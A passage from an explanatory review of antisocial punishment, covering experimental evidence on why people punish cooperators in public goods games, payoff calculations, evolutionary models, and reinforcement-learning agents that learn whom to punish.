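Some players may punish cooperators to get ahead of them, because they care more about rank than earnings. In the standard game, a player who spends 1 token to take 3 from someone gains 2 tokens relative to that person. If this is their motive, antisocial punishment should become rarer when the punisher loses as much as the target, because punishing then leaves the gap between them unchanged.

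According to Sylwester and colleagues, experiments that vary the price of punishment give mixed support. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that antisocial punishment was common among Swiss participants when the target lost more than the punisher, but disappeared when both lost the same amount. Egas and Riedl (2008), who recruited Dutch speakers around the world, found that it declined but did not disappear. It made up 28 percent of all punishments when each unit the punisher spent took three from the target, and 22.3 percent and 18.5 percent in two versions where both lost the same amount.

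Even when punishers had to spend 3 units to take away 1, 13 percent of punishments were antisocial. These punishers lost more than their targets did, so a desire for a higher relative payoff can't explain their choice. Carpenter (2007) also found that American free riders who punished cooperators ignored the price of punishing.

Before punishment, a low contributor earns more than a high contributor in the same group, so a player trying to catch up with richer players has no reason to attack a more generous one. The explanation therefore also requires that players want to increase a lead they already have. Houser and Xiao (2010) found such a desire in a simpler game, where one person divided some money and the recipient could pay 1 dollar to deduct as much as they liked from the other's share. Two-thirds of those who punished deducted more than they needed to make the shares equal.

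A dislike of inequality could produce antisocial punishment in another way. As Thöni explains in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, a player who pays to punish a free rider falls behind contributors who don't, and may punish them too to narrow the gap. In the example from the first section, A spends 3 tokens on punishing D and ends with 21 tokens, while B has 24. If A spends one more token on punishing B, the gap shrinks from 3 tokens to 1. Both gave 20, so this counts as antisocial under Herrmann's definition, even though A is the only player punishing the free rider.

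Players can also compete over reputation. Someone who gives 10 tokens may seem generous next to people who give 5 but stingy next to people who give 20. If others are about to choose a partner, the person who gives 10 can compete by giving more or by punishing the more generous player.

In *Why Hate the Good Guy?*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested whether competition for partners increases the punishment of cooperators. They told some participants that they would compete to be chosen as partners for a later trust game, in which one player hands over money and relies on the other to return some. Participants punished cooperators more when they were competing than when no further game followed. Differences in contributions, punishment of free riders or understanding of the game did not explain the result. The Association for Psychological Science's article *"You're Making Us Look Bad!"* adds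 that Pleasant and Barclay checked whether people were merely retaliating for punishment in the previous round.

This is some of the best evidence for any single motive, because the experimenters changed the incentive itself. It shows that competition for partners can increase antisocial punishment. But most of the experiments described so far had no partner choice, so their players could have had this motive only if they brought a habit of competing from everyday life. The Conversation's general-audience article on the research, *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, reports that about 20 percent of all punishment in such experiments is directed at the most cooperative members.

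Competition between groups has a similar effect. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment with Swiss army platoons. When the platoons competed, soldiers punished members of the other platoon whether or not they had cooperated. Without competition, belonging to a different platoon did not lead people to punish cooperators. Herrmann suggested that people in collectivist societies might see the strangers in a laboratory as outsiders, which could help explain the differences between cities.

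### Resentment of do-gooders, or of anyone unusual

Low contributors may resent generous people even when nobody is choosing partners. A generous person shows that others could have given more, and psychologists call the resulting hostility "do-gooder derogation". In an experiment by Parks and Stone (2010), American participants voted to expel the most selfish members of their group, and also members who gave a lot and took little.

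Conformity could also explain some antisocial punishment. People may punish anyone who departs from what most others do, and a player who gives far more than the rest is as unusual as one who gives far less. If so, cooperators should be punished least where most people cooperate, whereas they should be at greater risk there if defectors punish them because they resent the pressure to cooperate.

Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, compared these predictions in two experiments with 544 and 495 people. Each participant played 25 scored rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player gained 10 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 points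 and the cooperator lost 10. Participants could then spend 1, 2 or 3 points to take ten times as many away from the other player.

The partner changed every round, and a computer program chose the partners' moves. For half the participants, 60 percent of partners cooperated, and for the others, 60 percent defected. Participants knew in advance which type would be more common. Philippsen and colleagues called punishment antisocial only when a defector punished a cooperator.

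They also estimated how often people would punish for no particular reason, using rounds in which both players had cooperated. If b is that background rate and P is the probability of punishment prompted specifically by the partner's cooperation, a defector punishes a cooperator with probability

P + (1 − P) × b

For example, if the background rate is 5 percent and defectors punish cooperators 14.5 percent of the time, P is 10 percent. This correction removes some of the punishment unrelated to the target's behaviour.

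In both experiments, antisocial punishment was higher when most partners cooperated, contrary to the conformity explanation. Cooperators facing mostly cooperators were also much more likely to punish a defector than defectors facing mostly defectors were to punish a cooperator. If people cared only about deviation from the majority, the two rates should have been the same. Conformity did seem to affect the punishment of defectors, since participants punished them more when defection was rarer.

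The effect on antisocial punishment was very small. The effect sizes were 0.03 and 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.1 small. But the second experiment also ruled out revenge as an explanation, because partners had no way to punish the participants. Defectors still punished cooperators more when cooperation was common.

Philippsen and colleagues suggest that people who defect among cooperators feel embarrassed and blame the cooperators for it. This remains an interpretation, because they varied how many partners cooperated, not how embarrassed participants felt. Few low contributors in Cheung's experiment singled out the people who gave more for punishment, which also makes it doubtful that such resentment is widespread.

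Conformity may matter more in groups than in pairs, where people can't see a majority when they punish. A 60 percent majority may also be too weak to create a norm. Conformity would produce the U-shaped pattern found in Kuběna's groups of twelve, but resentment of the very top contributors would explain the upper end equally well.

### Cruelty and encouragement

Some people may simply enjoy causing harm. In a Dutch experiment (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009), participants could destroy a partner's money without fear of retaliation, and did so in 40 percent of decisions. Abbink and Herrmann (2011) found that Ukrainian participants, who had no earlier harm to avenge, destroyed money about 11 percent of the time when the partner could tell what had happened and about 25 percent when they could hide the cause.

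It is hard to know how much cruelty this punishment reveals. Sylwester and colleagues raise the possibility that people may punish because it is the only interesting thing to do in the experiment. When participants in another experiment could pay to reward others as well as to punish them, punishment almost disappeared. If they had a strong taste for harm, they should have kept punishing even with a kinder option. A general taste for harm would also not explain why players punish a cooperator rather than someone else.

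Antisocial punishers may instead want the target to contribute more. A player who gives nothing benefits when someone else raises a contribution from 5 tokens to 15. Hidden identities make this easier to achieve, because the target may assume that a generous player made the deduction and feel that it was deserved. In *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, Bryson, Mitchell and Powers found cases in the 2008 data where the lowest contributor punished the second lowest, and they interpret these as attempts to raise the target's contribution.

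Herrmann found another sign that antisocial punishers want their targets to contribute more. In most participant pools, they punished a target less heavily the more that person had contributed, and so the less that person had left to give. This motive can't explain why they punish someone who already gives all 20 tokens, unless they want to stop that person from giving less in future.

An experiment by Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) is harder to reconcile with encouragement. Players could express disapproval with points that cost nobody any money. They used these points against lower contributors but not against higher ones, though they did punish higher contributors when punishment took money away. If they were mainly trying to send higher contributors a message, they should have used the free points against them too. The result fits a wish to reduce the target's earnings.

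### Mistakes and unpredictable fines

Some players may punish cooperators because they misunderstand the game or press the wrong key. Experimenters usually test participants before starting, but people who pass can still make mistakes. If confusion were the main cause, we might expect better-educated participants to punish antisocially less often. Gächter and Herrmann (2011) found the opposite in one-round games in rural and urban Russia, where people with a university degree punished antisocially more often than those without one.

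A player with false information about contributions may also punish a cooperator by mistake, while trying to punish a free rider. The experiment by Salahshour and colleagues has limited relevance to this explanation because its players had accurate information about everyone's contribution. The experiment varied the size of the fine instead. In the control condition, each unit spent on punishment took exactly 3 from the target. In the noisiest condition, it took a random amount between 0 and 6, with the same average of 3.

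Average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 units with fixed fines to 0.93 with the noisiest ones. Average earnings per round fell from 10.1 units to 5.6. The players could see that their targets had contributed more than they did, so misreading contributions can't explain the increase.

Part of the increase in antisocial punishment under noisier fines may come from opportunity. In this study, punishment counts as antisocial only if the target gave strictly more than the punisher, and few players have the chance to punish such a person when many give nearly everything. With fixed fines, 62 percent of players gave at least 8 of their 10 units on average, compared with 31 percent under the noisiest fines. But antisocial punishment also increased among cases with the same gap between the punisher's and target's contributions, so opportunity wasn't the only reason.

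One proposed explanation is that an unexpectedly large fine seems unfair and angers the target, who then punishes others and makes them angry in turn. If so, noise in the fines would be a cause of revenge rather than an alternative explanation to it. The experiment wasn't designed to test this. A test could check whether players who had just received an unusually large fine punished more than players who had received an unusually small one for the same number of points.

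### How much each motive can carry

None of these experiments divides antisocial punishment into shares by motive, but a reanalysis of the 2008 data gives a rough limit for some of them. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, compared each target's contribution with the group's median in that round. Players used 46 percent of their 33,600 opportunities to punish when the target was below the median, 8 percent when the target was at it, and 18 percent when the target was above it. (The percentages are rates within each of the three categories.)

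Confusion, boredom and indiscriminate cruelty should lead people to punish median contributors about as often as high contributors. If so, they explain at most 8 of the 18 percentage points for high contributors. The other 10 points require a motive that depends on the target having given more than most, such as revenge on suspected punishers, resentment, conformity or competition over reputation.

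The limit is approximate because the three categories draw on different groups. In a group where everyone gives 20 tokens, every target is at the median and there is little punishment, which lowers the 8 percent figure. Comparing targets within the same group and round would give a better estimate. The figures also include some punishment of high contributors by people who gave even more, which isn't antisocial by Herrmann's definition.

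Eriksson and colleagues also found that people who punished high contributors more often tended to punish low contributors more often too. The correlation within groups averaged 0.29 and was positive in all 16 cities, ranging from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh. How much people contributed when punishment was impossible did not predict how often they punished low contributors. Some people therefore punish more readily than others, whatever the reason.

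That readiness differs from punishing at random. In a further experiment with 160 people in Sweden, Eriksson and colleagues had another member of the group decide how much of each player's money to contribute. Players punished this person more for contributing a lot than for contributing a little. Among those who had punished low contributors but never high ones in the ordinary game, 60 percent punished at least one high contribution made on their behalf. They had an obvious grievance, since someone else had given their money away.

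Of the motives that depend on the target's behaviour, revenge has the broadest support in repeated games with hidden punishers. It probably explains only a limited part of antisocial punishment there, since its effect was modest in Salahshour's experiment and the level of antisocial punishment did not change in Nikiforakis's. It cannot explain any in first rounds, one-round games or Philippsen's second experiment. Competition over reputation can explain a good deal of antisocial punishment where people choose partners, but there is little evidence that it does so elsewhere. Resentment has a measurable but very small effect in pairs, and encouragement is a plausible motive mainly when the target has given little.

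One person can also act on several motives at almost the same time. Sylwester and colleagues calculate that over the ten rounds, more than half the participants in Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh punished both people who contributed less than they did and people who contributed as much or more. Some did both in a single round. A player who has just lost 9 tokens may punish one person for giving nothing and another on suspicion of causing the loss, and the record of play will contain the two deductions but not the reasons for them.

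## When harming a cooperator pays the punisher

Evolution and reward learning favour punishing cooperators only when the punisher comes out ahead, whatever the motive. In evolutionary models, strategies with higher earnings spread because successful players have more offspring or because others copy them.

### What a single strike costs

If D spends 3 tokens to take 9 from A and nothing else changes, D is 3 tokens poorer. If A reacts by contributing less, D also loses income from the pot. At the rate Fu and Putterman estimated, that loss would be about half a token for three points.

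Punishing a low contributor can pay for itself if the target then gives more. By the same estimates, a punishment point from someone who gave more than the target raises the punisher's income from the pot by about 0.24 tokens a round. If the increase lasted, the punisher would recover the cost of the point in five rounds. If the punisher had given no more than the target, recovering the cost would take 13 rounds, which is longer than the standard ten-round game.

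### Getting ahead of the others

A player can lose tokens and still gain ground if others lose more. Each point gains the punisher 2 tokens on the target, but the other members of the group lose nothing. In a group of n players, the average loss among everyone except the punisher is 3/(n − 1), so the punisher's position relative to that average changes by

−1 + 3/(n − 1)

| Group size | Gain on the target | Gain on the average of the others |
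|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | −0.25 |
| 12 | +2 | −0.73 |

In the standard group of four, the punisher gains nothing relative to the average of the other three players. B and C benefit most if D punishes A. Each pays nothing and gains 1.33 tokens relative to the average of the other three. Even players who care only about their standing would therefore prefer someone else to punish.

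Whether selection favors punishing a cooperator depends on how many players compete with one another, which may be many more than the group contains. The calculation above applies if four players compete only among themselves. But if they belong to a population of thousands in which the most successful strategies spread, taking 3 tokens from one competitor barely changes the average payoff, and the punisher has still lost 1 token.

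By this calculation, D also has no reason to choose a cooperator as the target, since the result is the same whoever loses the 3 tokens. Cooperators are in fact worse targets, because punishing them can reduce their later contributions. If A responds by withholding 1 token, A ends up 0.6 tokens richer and D 0.4 tokens poorer, so D loses 1 token relative to A.

Relative payoffs matter to a learning agent only if they enter its reward. An agent rewarded only for its own tokens gains nothing from a rival's loss, but one rewarded for finishing first might.

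### Deterring the people who punish

A free rider has a better reason to punish cooperators if doing so stops them from punishing back. Each point D avoids saves 3 tokens, and each point D assigns costs 1. If the punishment has no other effects, D therefore gains when it prevents more than one point for every three D assigns.

Usually it will have some. Suppose D assigns s points. As a result, D avoids a points later on, receives r extra points in revenge, and the others contribute x fewer tokens in total. The strike pays if

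3a > s + 3r + 0.4x

Suppose A assigns 3 points to D every round, which costs D 9 tokens each time, and D spends 3 tokens to strike back. If A skips the next punishment and otherwise plays as before, D gains 6 tokens overall. If A also withholds its 20-token contribution that round, D loses 8 tokens of income from the pot and ends up 2 tokens worse off. For striking back to pay, D therefore needs A to stop punishing but keep contributing.

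D could also avoid punishment by contributing, but giving 20 tokens costs D a net 12 tokens every round, while punishing A once costs 3. With nine rounds left, A's punishments would cost D 81 tokens, so D would break even on average if punishing A once had a one in 27 chance of stopping them all.

Hidden identities make deterrence harder. If D picks one of three contributors at random and only one of them is the punisher, the required chance of success triples to one in nine. The punisher also has to work out that punishing D provoked the strike. In the last round, D has no future punishment to deter.

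Free riders have few other ways to deter a punisher. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) argues that punishment is useful mainly in groups, because a player who stops cooperating hurts everyone in the group, while a punisher can single out one person. In a pair, withholding cooperation affects only the partner. D contributes nothing and so has no cooperation to withhold, which leaves punishment as the only way D can harm A in response to anything A does.

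Models support the idea that retaliation can benefit the retaliator in this way. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021), players can give up some of their payoff to find out whether others have recently retaliated. Retaliating then builds a reputation that keeps later opponents away, which can make up for the payoff lost by retaliating. Players in this model don't decide whether to contribute to a public good, so the benefit comes from deterrence alone. Wolff's model does include a social dilemma, and in it punishment can raise cooperation despite retaliation, but it can't stabilise full cooperation once random mutations keep introducing other strategies.

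The experimental evidence that deterrence works on people is mixed. The threat of counter-punishment made Nikiforakis's participants less willing to punish free riders. But punished people often strike back, which adds to r in the formula. In the trust experiment reported in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022), 44 percent of those whose partner defected in the first round paid to punish the partner. The punished partners did not become more generous in the next round, and they were more likely to punish in return.

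Those targets had returned 40 percent or less of what they received, so the experiment tested the punishment of defectors. A free rider who punishes a cooperator has no obvious reason to expect a milder response. The review *Punishment* (2019) points out that most studies in which the option to punish raised cooperation gave targets no way to retaliate, so those studies can't show how much retaliation hurts punishers.

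### Rivals for a partner or a resource

In the standard game, D benefits from A's contributions and would gain nothing from A's absence. That changes when both want something only one of them can have, such as a scarce resource or a place as somebody's partner. If the prize is worth 30 tokens, a strike that costs D 3 tokens is profitable on average if it raises D's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, ignoring any income D loses from the pot.

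Competition for partners also gives D a reason to punish a cooperator in particular. If people prefer generous partners, the most generous player is the main rival. This fits Pleasant and Barclay's finding that participants punished cooperators more when competing to be chosen. To benefit D, the punishment must still improve D's chances of being chosen, for example by making A give less or by casting doubt on A's reputation. It could backfire if the people choosing a partner can see who punished whom.

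### Norms that punishment can hold in place

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) pointed out that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. The argument works if people punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers. Complying with the rule is then worthwhile if it is less of a burden than the expected punishment, and so is enforcing it, whether or not the rule is useful.

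Suppose a group has a rule against giving more than 5 tokens, and A gives 20. If B doesn't spend 3 tokens to punish A, two other members will each give B 1 punishment point, which will cost B 6 tokens in total. B therefore saves 3 tokens by punishing a cooperator. If everyone obeys the rule, B rarely has to spend anything on punishment. But the others can only enforce the requirement to punish if they can see whether B punished A. Players can't see this in the standard game, so the rule would have to be enforced by people who punish rule-breakers without being pressured to.

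The folk theorem, a general result in game theory, leads to a similar conclusion. If a game has no known last round and the players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. Without punishment, a player in the standard game can always secure 20 tokens a round by keeping everything. With punishment, the other three can each assign that player 10 points, which removes 90 tokens and leaves the player with −70. Players could already sustain full cooperation, which pays everyone 32 tokens, without punishment. Punishment adds outcomes in which at least one player earns less than 20.

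Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a wasteful norm. They had 232 students in Melbourne play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player received 30 units a round and could contribute up to 20 to a shared pot. In one version, every unit in the pot paid each player 0.25 units, so contributing left the group's total unchanged. In the other, it paid each player 0.2 units, so the group lost a fifth of everything contributed. Half the groups could punish at the usual rate, spending 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 3.

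| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

In the wasteful version, the extra contributions cost each player an average of 10.8 units over the 20 rounds, not counting losses from punishment. People who had given more than the others in their group did most of the punishing, and those who had given less received most of it.

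To test whether a shared norm explained this, Abbink and colleagues asked another 115 people to rate how appropriate each contribution was in the wasteful game. They rewarded people for choosing the most common rating, so the ratings reflect what participants thought others believed. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group. Among the 30 who saw the record of a group that could punish, those who saw more punishment rated giving nothing as less appropriate (the correlation between punishment seen and this rating was −0.665).

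Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some of the punishment may have been extortion. In the wasteful version, a player who spends 3 units on punishment and thereby gets someone else to contribute 20 receives 4 units from the pot. This 1-unit gain would make punishing profitable even without any norm, although the group as a whole loses.

Either way, the experiment shows that people will use punishment to keep up behaviour that harms the group. It doesn't show them enforcing a norm of low contributions against cooperators. By Herrmann's definition, which is the usual one, most of the punishment was prosocial because the targets had given less than the punishers. But that definition assumes that contributing helps the group, and here it didn't.

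### Why antisocial punishment undoes the benefit in optional games

Evolutionary models go beyond these single decisions to show which strategies spread when they all compete. In one influential group of models, players can opt out of the public goods game. Those who do, known as loners, receive a fixed payoff that is higher than what everyone gets when nobody contributes, but lower than what they get when cooperation is widespread (*Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, 2025).

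Suppose players meet in groups of five, a contribution costs 1 token, the pot triples in value, and loners receive 1 token. If everyone takes part and defects, each earns nothing, so loners do better and spread. Once most players are loners, few take part. If only two do, each contributed token returns 1.5 to its contributor, so even a selfish player gains by contributing. Two cooperators earn 2 tokens each, more than the loners get, so cooperators spread. As more players join, the return on a contributed token falls below 1, defectors do better than cooperators, and the cycle starts again.

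*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) extended the model to include cooperators who punish defectors. In a compulsory game, a few such punishers can't get established among defectors, because punishing almost everyone they meet lowers their own payoff. Making the game optional helps them, because loners first replace the defectors, and the punishers can then replace the loners. Once punishers are common, most of the group punishes any defector who appears, so defectors do badly.

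Rand and Nowak removed the restriction on who can punish. In their model, cooperators, defectors and loners can each punish any combination of the three types, which gives 24 strategies. With all 24 available, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment over a wide range of conditions.

The earlier mechanism can fail at the step from loners to cooperators. While everyone stays out, loners who would punish cooperators have none to punish, so they lose nothing and can become common by chance. Suppose two cooperators then appear in a group with three of these loners, and each act of punishment costs the punisher 0.3 tokens and the target 1. Each cooperator earns 2 tokens from the game and loses 3 to punishment, ending with −1. Each loner starts with 1 token and spends 0.6 on punishing, ending with 0.4. The loners still have more, so the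 cooperators don't spread.

In this model, punishment protects a strategy against the competitors most likely to replace it. This is why cooperators gain from punishing defectors and loners gain from punishing cooperators. Both kinds of punishment arise in the model without anger or a sense of fairness.

The result depends heavily on letting loners punish people in a game they have chosen not to play. García and Traulsen (2012) found that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but loners can't. The model also assumes that anyone can meet anyone else, and that new strategies appear so rarely that one usually takes over before the next arrives. The standard laboratory game has no loners, so the model can't directly explain why participants in Athens or Muscat punished cooperators.

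### When defectors leave the punishing to others

In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) changed who meets whom by putting players on a square grid, where each interacts only with near neighbours. Every player had to take part and followed one of four strategies: cooperate without punishing, cooperate and punish defectors, defect without punishing, or defect and punish cooperators.

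Players belong to overlapping groups of five. Each cooperator contributes 1, and the pot grows by a factor r before the group shares it equally. A player whom all four others punish pays a fine of β, and a player who punishes all four others pays a cost of γ. With fewer punishers or targets, the amounts shrink in proportion. A defector who punishes cooperators therefore earns, in one group,

r × (cooperators)/5 − β × (punishing cooperators)/4 − γ × (cooperators)/4

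where "cooperators" includes those who punish. A defector who doesn't punish earns the same without the last term.

After comparing payoffs with a neighbour, a player may copy the neighbour's strategy. The chance is 50 percent if both earn the same and about 88 percent if the neighbour earns 1 unit more. Strategies that do well therefore spread across the grid.

When r is 3.8, cooperators can survive without any punishment, because they form clusters and benefit from one another's contributions. Antisocial punishers then survive only under a very narrow range of fines and costs. When r is 3, clustering alone can't sustain cooperators. If the grid contains only the two punishing strategies, the cooperators die out whatever the fine and the cost. Adding defectors who don't punish can instead let punishing cooperators take over the whole grid.

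The last term of the formula explains why. Both kinds of defector earn the same away from cooperators, but those who punish earn less when they are next to cooperators. With a punishment cost of 0.36 and two cooperators in the group, they earn 0.18 units less. Defectors who don't punish therefore replace antisocial punishers wherever the two meet near a cluster of cooperators.

They form a thin layer around the cluster, which keeps the antisocial punishers away from it. The layer spreads into the antisocial punishers' territory, while the punishing cooperators advance into the layer from behind. When no antisocial punishers remain, the cooperators take over the rest of the layer.

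Szolnoki and Perc tested this explanation by starting a simulation with two clusters of punishing cooperators on the same grid. The large cluster sat directly among antisocial punishers, while the small one had a protective layer of ordinary defectors around it. The large cluster shrank, and the small one grew until it filled the grid.

Raising the cost of punishment can therefore help cooperation, because it gives defectors who don't punish a larger advantage over those who do. With a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.36, cooperators who punished took over. With a fine of 0.52 and a cost of only 0.065, three strategies replaced one another on the grid in an endless cycle. Antisocial punishers replaced cooperators who punished, those cooperators replaced ordinary defectors, and ordinary defectors replaced antisocial punishers. At still lower costs, antisocial punishers could take over completely.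 But if the cost was too high relative to the fine, both kinds of cooperator died out.

This result requires players to keep the same neighbours. When everyone can meet everyone else, no protective layer can form, and defectors win whenever r is smaller than the group size. The population also has to be large. On a grid of 640,000 players, cooperators who punish nearly disappeared before one surviving cluster began to grow. Rand, Armao and colleagues had concluded in 2010 that antisocial punishment stops cooperation from evolving on a grid. Szolnoki and Perc attribute that conclusion partly to grids too small for such a cluster to emerge.

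Szolnoki and Perc suggest that antisocial punishment may do little damage in human societies because people, like the players in their model, deal mostly with a limited set of others. That goes further than the model can support. Its players follow fixed strategies and copy successful neighbours, and the pattern has thousands of rounds to develop, whereas Herrmann's participants played only ten.

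Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, found that prosocial punishment can evolve even without spatial structure if players contribute to a shared pool that funds punishment.

Neither Rand and Nowak's model nor the grid model includes retaliation. An antisocial punisher punishes cooperators because that is its strategy, whether or not a cooperator has ever punished it. The models therefore show that selection can favour antisocial punishment, or fail to remove it, even when it is not a response to earlier harm.

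### When retaliation stops being flexible

A player who learns to retaliate only when it benefits them may be easy to exploit, because others can keep attacking until the player stops retaliating. *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a repeated game between a thief and a victim. The thief decides whether to steal, and the victim then decides whether to accept a loss in order to punish the theft.

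For example, let a theft transfer 3 tokens, and let punishment cost the victim 1 token and the thief 5.

| What happens | Thief | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft without punishment | +3 | −3 |
| Theft with punishment | −2 | −4 |

The game has two stable outcomes. In one, the victim never punishes, so the thief should always steal, and punishing a thief who will steal regardless only wastes the victim's token. In the other, the victim punishes every theft, so the thief should stop, and both end up with 0. Each player therefore wants the other to adapt.

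Now suppose the thief and the victim both learn from rewards. Each time the victim punishes, the immediate effect is that the victim loses 4 tokens instead of 3. The benefit comes later, and only if the thief learns to stop stealing before the victim learns to stop punishing. Otherwise, the victim keeps losing 3 tokens a round.

Morris and colleagues combined learning with evolution and found that the effect of selection depends on how the players learn. Selection makes behaviour rigid in whichever role would otherwise back down first. If the victim would back down first, retaliation becomes fixed and theft remains flexible, so the thief does best by learning which victims punish and leaving them alone.

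Selection can make retaliation permanent by changing what the learner finds rewarding. If punishing a thief brings the victim an inborn reward worth 2 tokens, punishing feels like a loss of 2, while letting the theft go still feels like a loss of 3, so the victim will keep punishing even if the thief never stops. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) reports this result from an earlier simulation in which agents' inborn rewards could evolve. The agents evolved a bias towards punishing that was too strong for experience to undo, but they could still learn whether to steal.

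In other models too, learners who respond only to their own payoffs can lose out. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (2021) concludes that learners need some built-in bias to avoid exploitation. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) found that selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games when learning rules could evolve. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) notes that selection can also favour a preference for reducing other players' success.

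A fixed habit of retaliating only helps against opponents who can learn. In the example, if the thief always steals, a victim who always punishes loses 4 tokens a round instead of 3. The same two players also have to meet often enough for the thief to learn.

The thief in this game harms the victim first, and there is no public good, so the model concerns ordinary retaliation. But a free rider who has just lost 9 tokens to punishment is in a similar position to the victim. If people have inherited a taste for revenge that responds to a loss whether or not they deserved it, free riders will sometimes punish cooperators even when they can't deter anyone. That would help explain why people in Salahshour's reshuffled groups punished strangers more after being punished themselves. An agent trained only to maximize its own tokens would start without this taste and would have to learn from experience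 whether retaliation earns it more tokens.

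## What reinforcement-learning agents do when they can punish

If agents trained only on their own rewards sacrifice reward to harm cooperators, the cause must be the payoffs or how the agents learn, and experimenters can change both.

Some experiments can't show antisocial punishment because only defectors can be punished. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), players on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma and learn by Q-learning. Each player keeps a table that scores every action in every situation, and adjusts the scores according to the rewards that follow. The only actions in the table are cooperating and defecting. Cooperators punish defectors with a set probability, so no player decides whether to punish or whom. The model can still show how agents respond to punishment.

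### Punishment that pays only against defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023; journal version 2025) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that many earlier studies had this restriction, and they built a simulation without it. Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds in each episode and a chance to punish after each round. With direct punishment, the two players can punish each other. With third-party punishment, two outsiders each decide whether to punish one of the players. Some populations have one kind of punishment and some have both. They ran each condition 20 times for 2,000 episodes.

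The agents use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of scores and estimates how much reward each action will bring, now and later. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate unless it is exploring. Each agent has separate networks for playing the game and for punishing, and a third for choosing a partner in the conditions that allow it. The punishing network receives as input only the two players' moves in the game just played.

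Dasgupta and Musolesi call punishment just if the target defected and unjust if the target cooperated, whatever the punisher did. Their definition of unjust punishment therefore includes cooperators punishing cooperators, which Rand and Nowak's definition leaves out, but excludes defectors punishing defectors, which Herrmann's definition includes.

Punishing costs the punisher 10 points and the target only 3, so it is far less efficient than in the standard game with people. To make up for this, Dasgupta and Musolesi gave agents a bonus for punishing defectors. They tried two sizes:

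| Target | Net result with a bonus of 7 | Net result with a bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | −3 | +2 |
| Cooperator | −10 | −10 |

With the smaller bonus, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection. Punishing a defector also raised an agent's public reputation by 2 points, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some populations, agents could use these reputations to choose partners, but that didn't make up for a loss of 3 points per punishment.

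In these failed populations, the little punishment that remained was eventually all just, because no cooperators were left to punish. A high share of just punishment therefore doesn't always mean that cooperation is succeeding.

With the larger bonus, all the populations learned to cooperate. An agent that punishes everyone can also make a profit if enough of its targets defect. If d is the share of defectors among the targets, the average result of a punishment is

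2d − 10(1 − d) = 12d − 10

which is positive only if d is more than 5/6, or about 83 percent. When 95 percent of targets defect, punishing everyone earns 1.4 points per target, only slightly less than the 1.9 points from punishing defectors alone. When half of them defect, punishing everyone loses 4 points per target, while punishing only defectors earns 1. The reward for telling the two apart is therefore small at first and grows as cooperation spreads.

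### The early spell of unjust punishment

Until about episode 185, populations with direct punishment punished the most of any condition and had the lowest share of just punishment. Cooperating gave agents little protection from punishment, so defection remained common.

From about episode 140, agents started to learn that punishing defectors benefited them, and they had many defectors to practise on. Cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. By episode 475, these populations punished less than any others, and nearly all the remaining punishment was just. About a tenth of the population still defected at the end, probably because too little punishment remained to deter them.

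Random moves explain part of the bad start. The exploration rate for punishing begins at 0.89, and half of all random choices are punishments, so agents at first punish at random in about 44 percent of their decisions. But random punishment hits cooperators and defectors in proportion to their numbers. It should have been more just in these populations than in those with third-party punishment, where cooperation spread sooner and there were more cooperators to hit. Dasgupta and Musolesi found the opposite. The networks may have favoured punishing cooperators by accident before they had learned much, since an untrained network's estimates are arbitrary.

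### Why third-party punishers kept hitting cooperators

With third-party punishment, agents punished mostly defectors from early on, and cooperation spread quickly. But some unjust punishment continued to the end, and its share of all punishment grew as cooperation increased.

Part of that growth occurs because cooperators become more common. Suppose agents always punish 90 percent of defectors and 2 percent of cooperators. When half the players cooperate, about 2 percent of punishments are unjust. When 95 percent cooperate, about 30 percent are, even though the agents tell defectors from cooperators just as well. The total amount of punishment is more informative than the unjust share. Populations with third-party punishment had fewer defectors than those with direct punishment but still punished more, so they must have punished cooperators more often.

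Exploration is an obvious possible cause of unjust punishment. The exploration rate for punishing never falls below 0.2, so about a tenth of decisions are still random punishments at the end of training. Suppose agents would otherwise punish every defector and no cooperator. With exploration, each defector has a 90 percent chance of being punished and each cooperator a 10 percent chance. If one player in ten defects, cooperators and defectors receive the same number of punishments, so half of all punishment is unjust.

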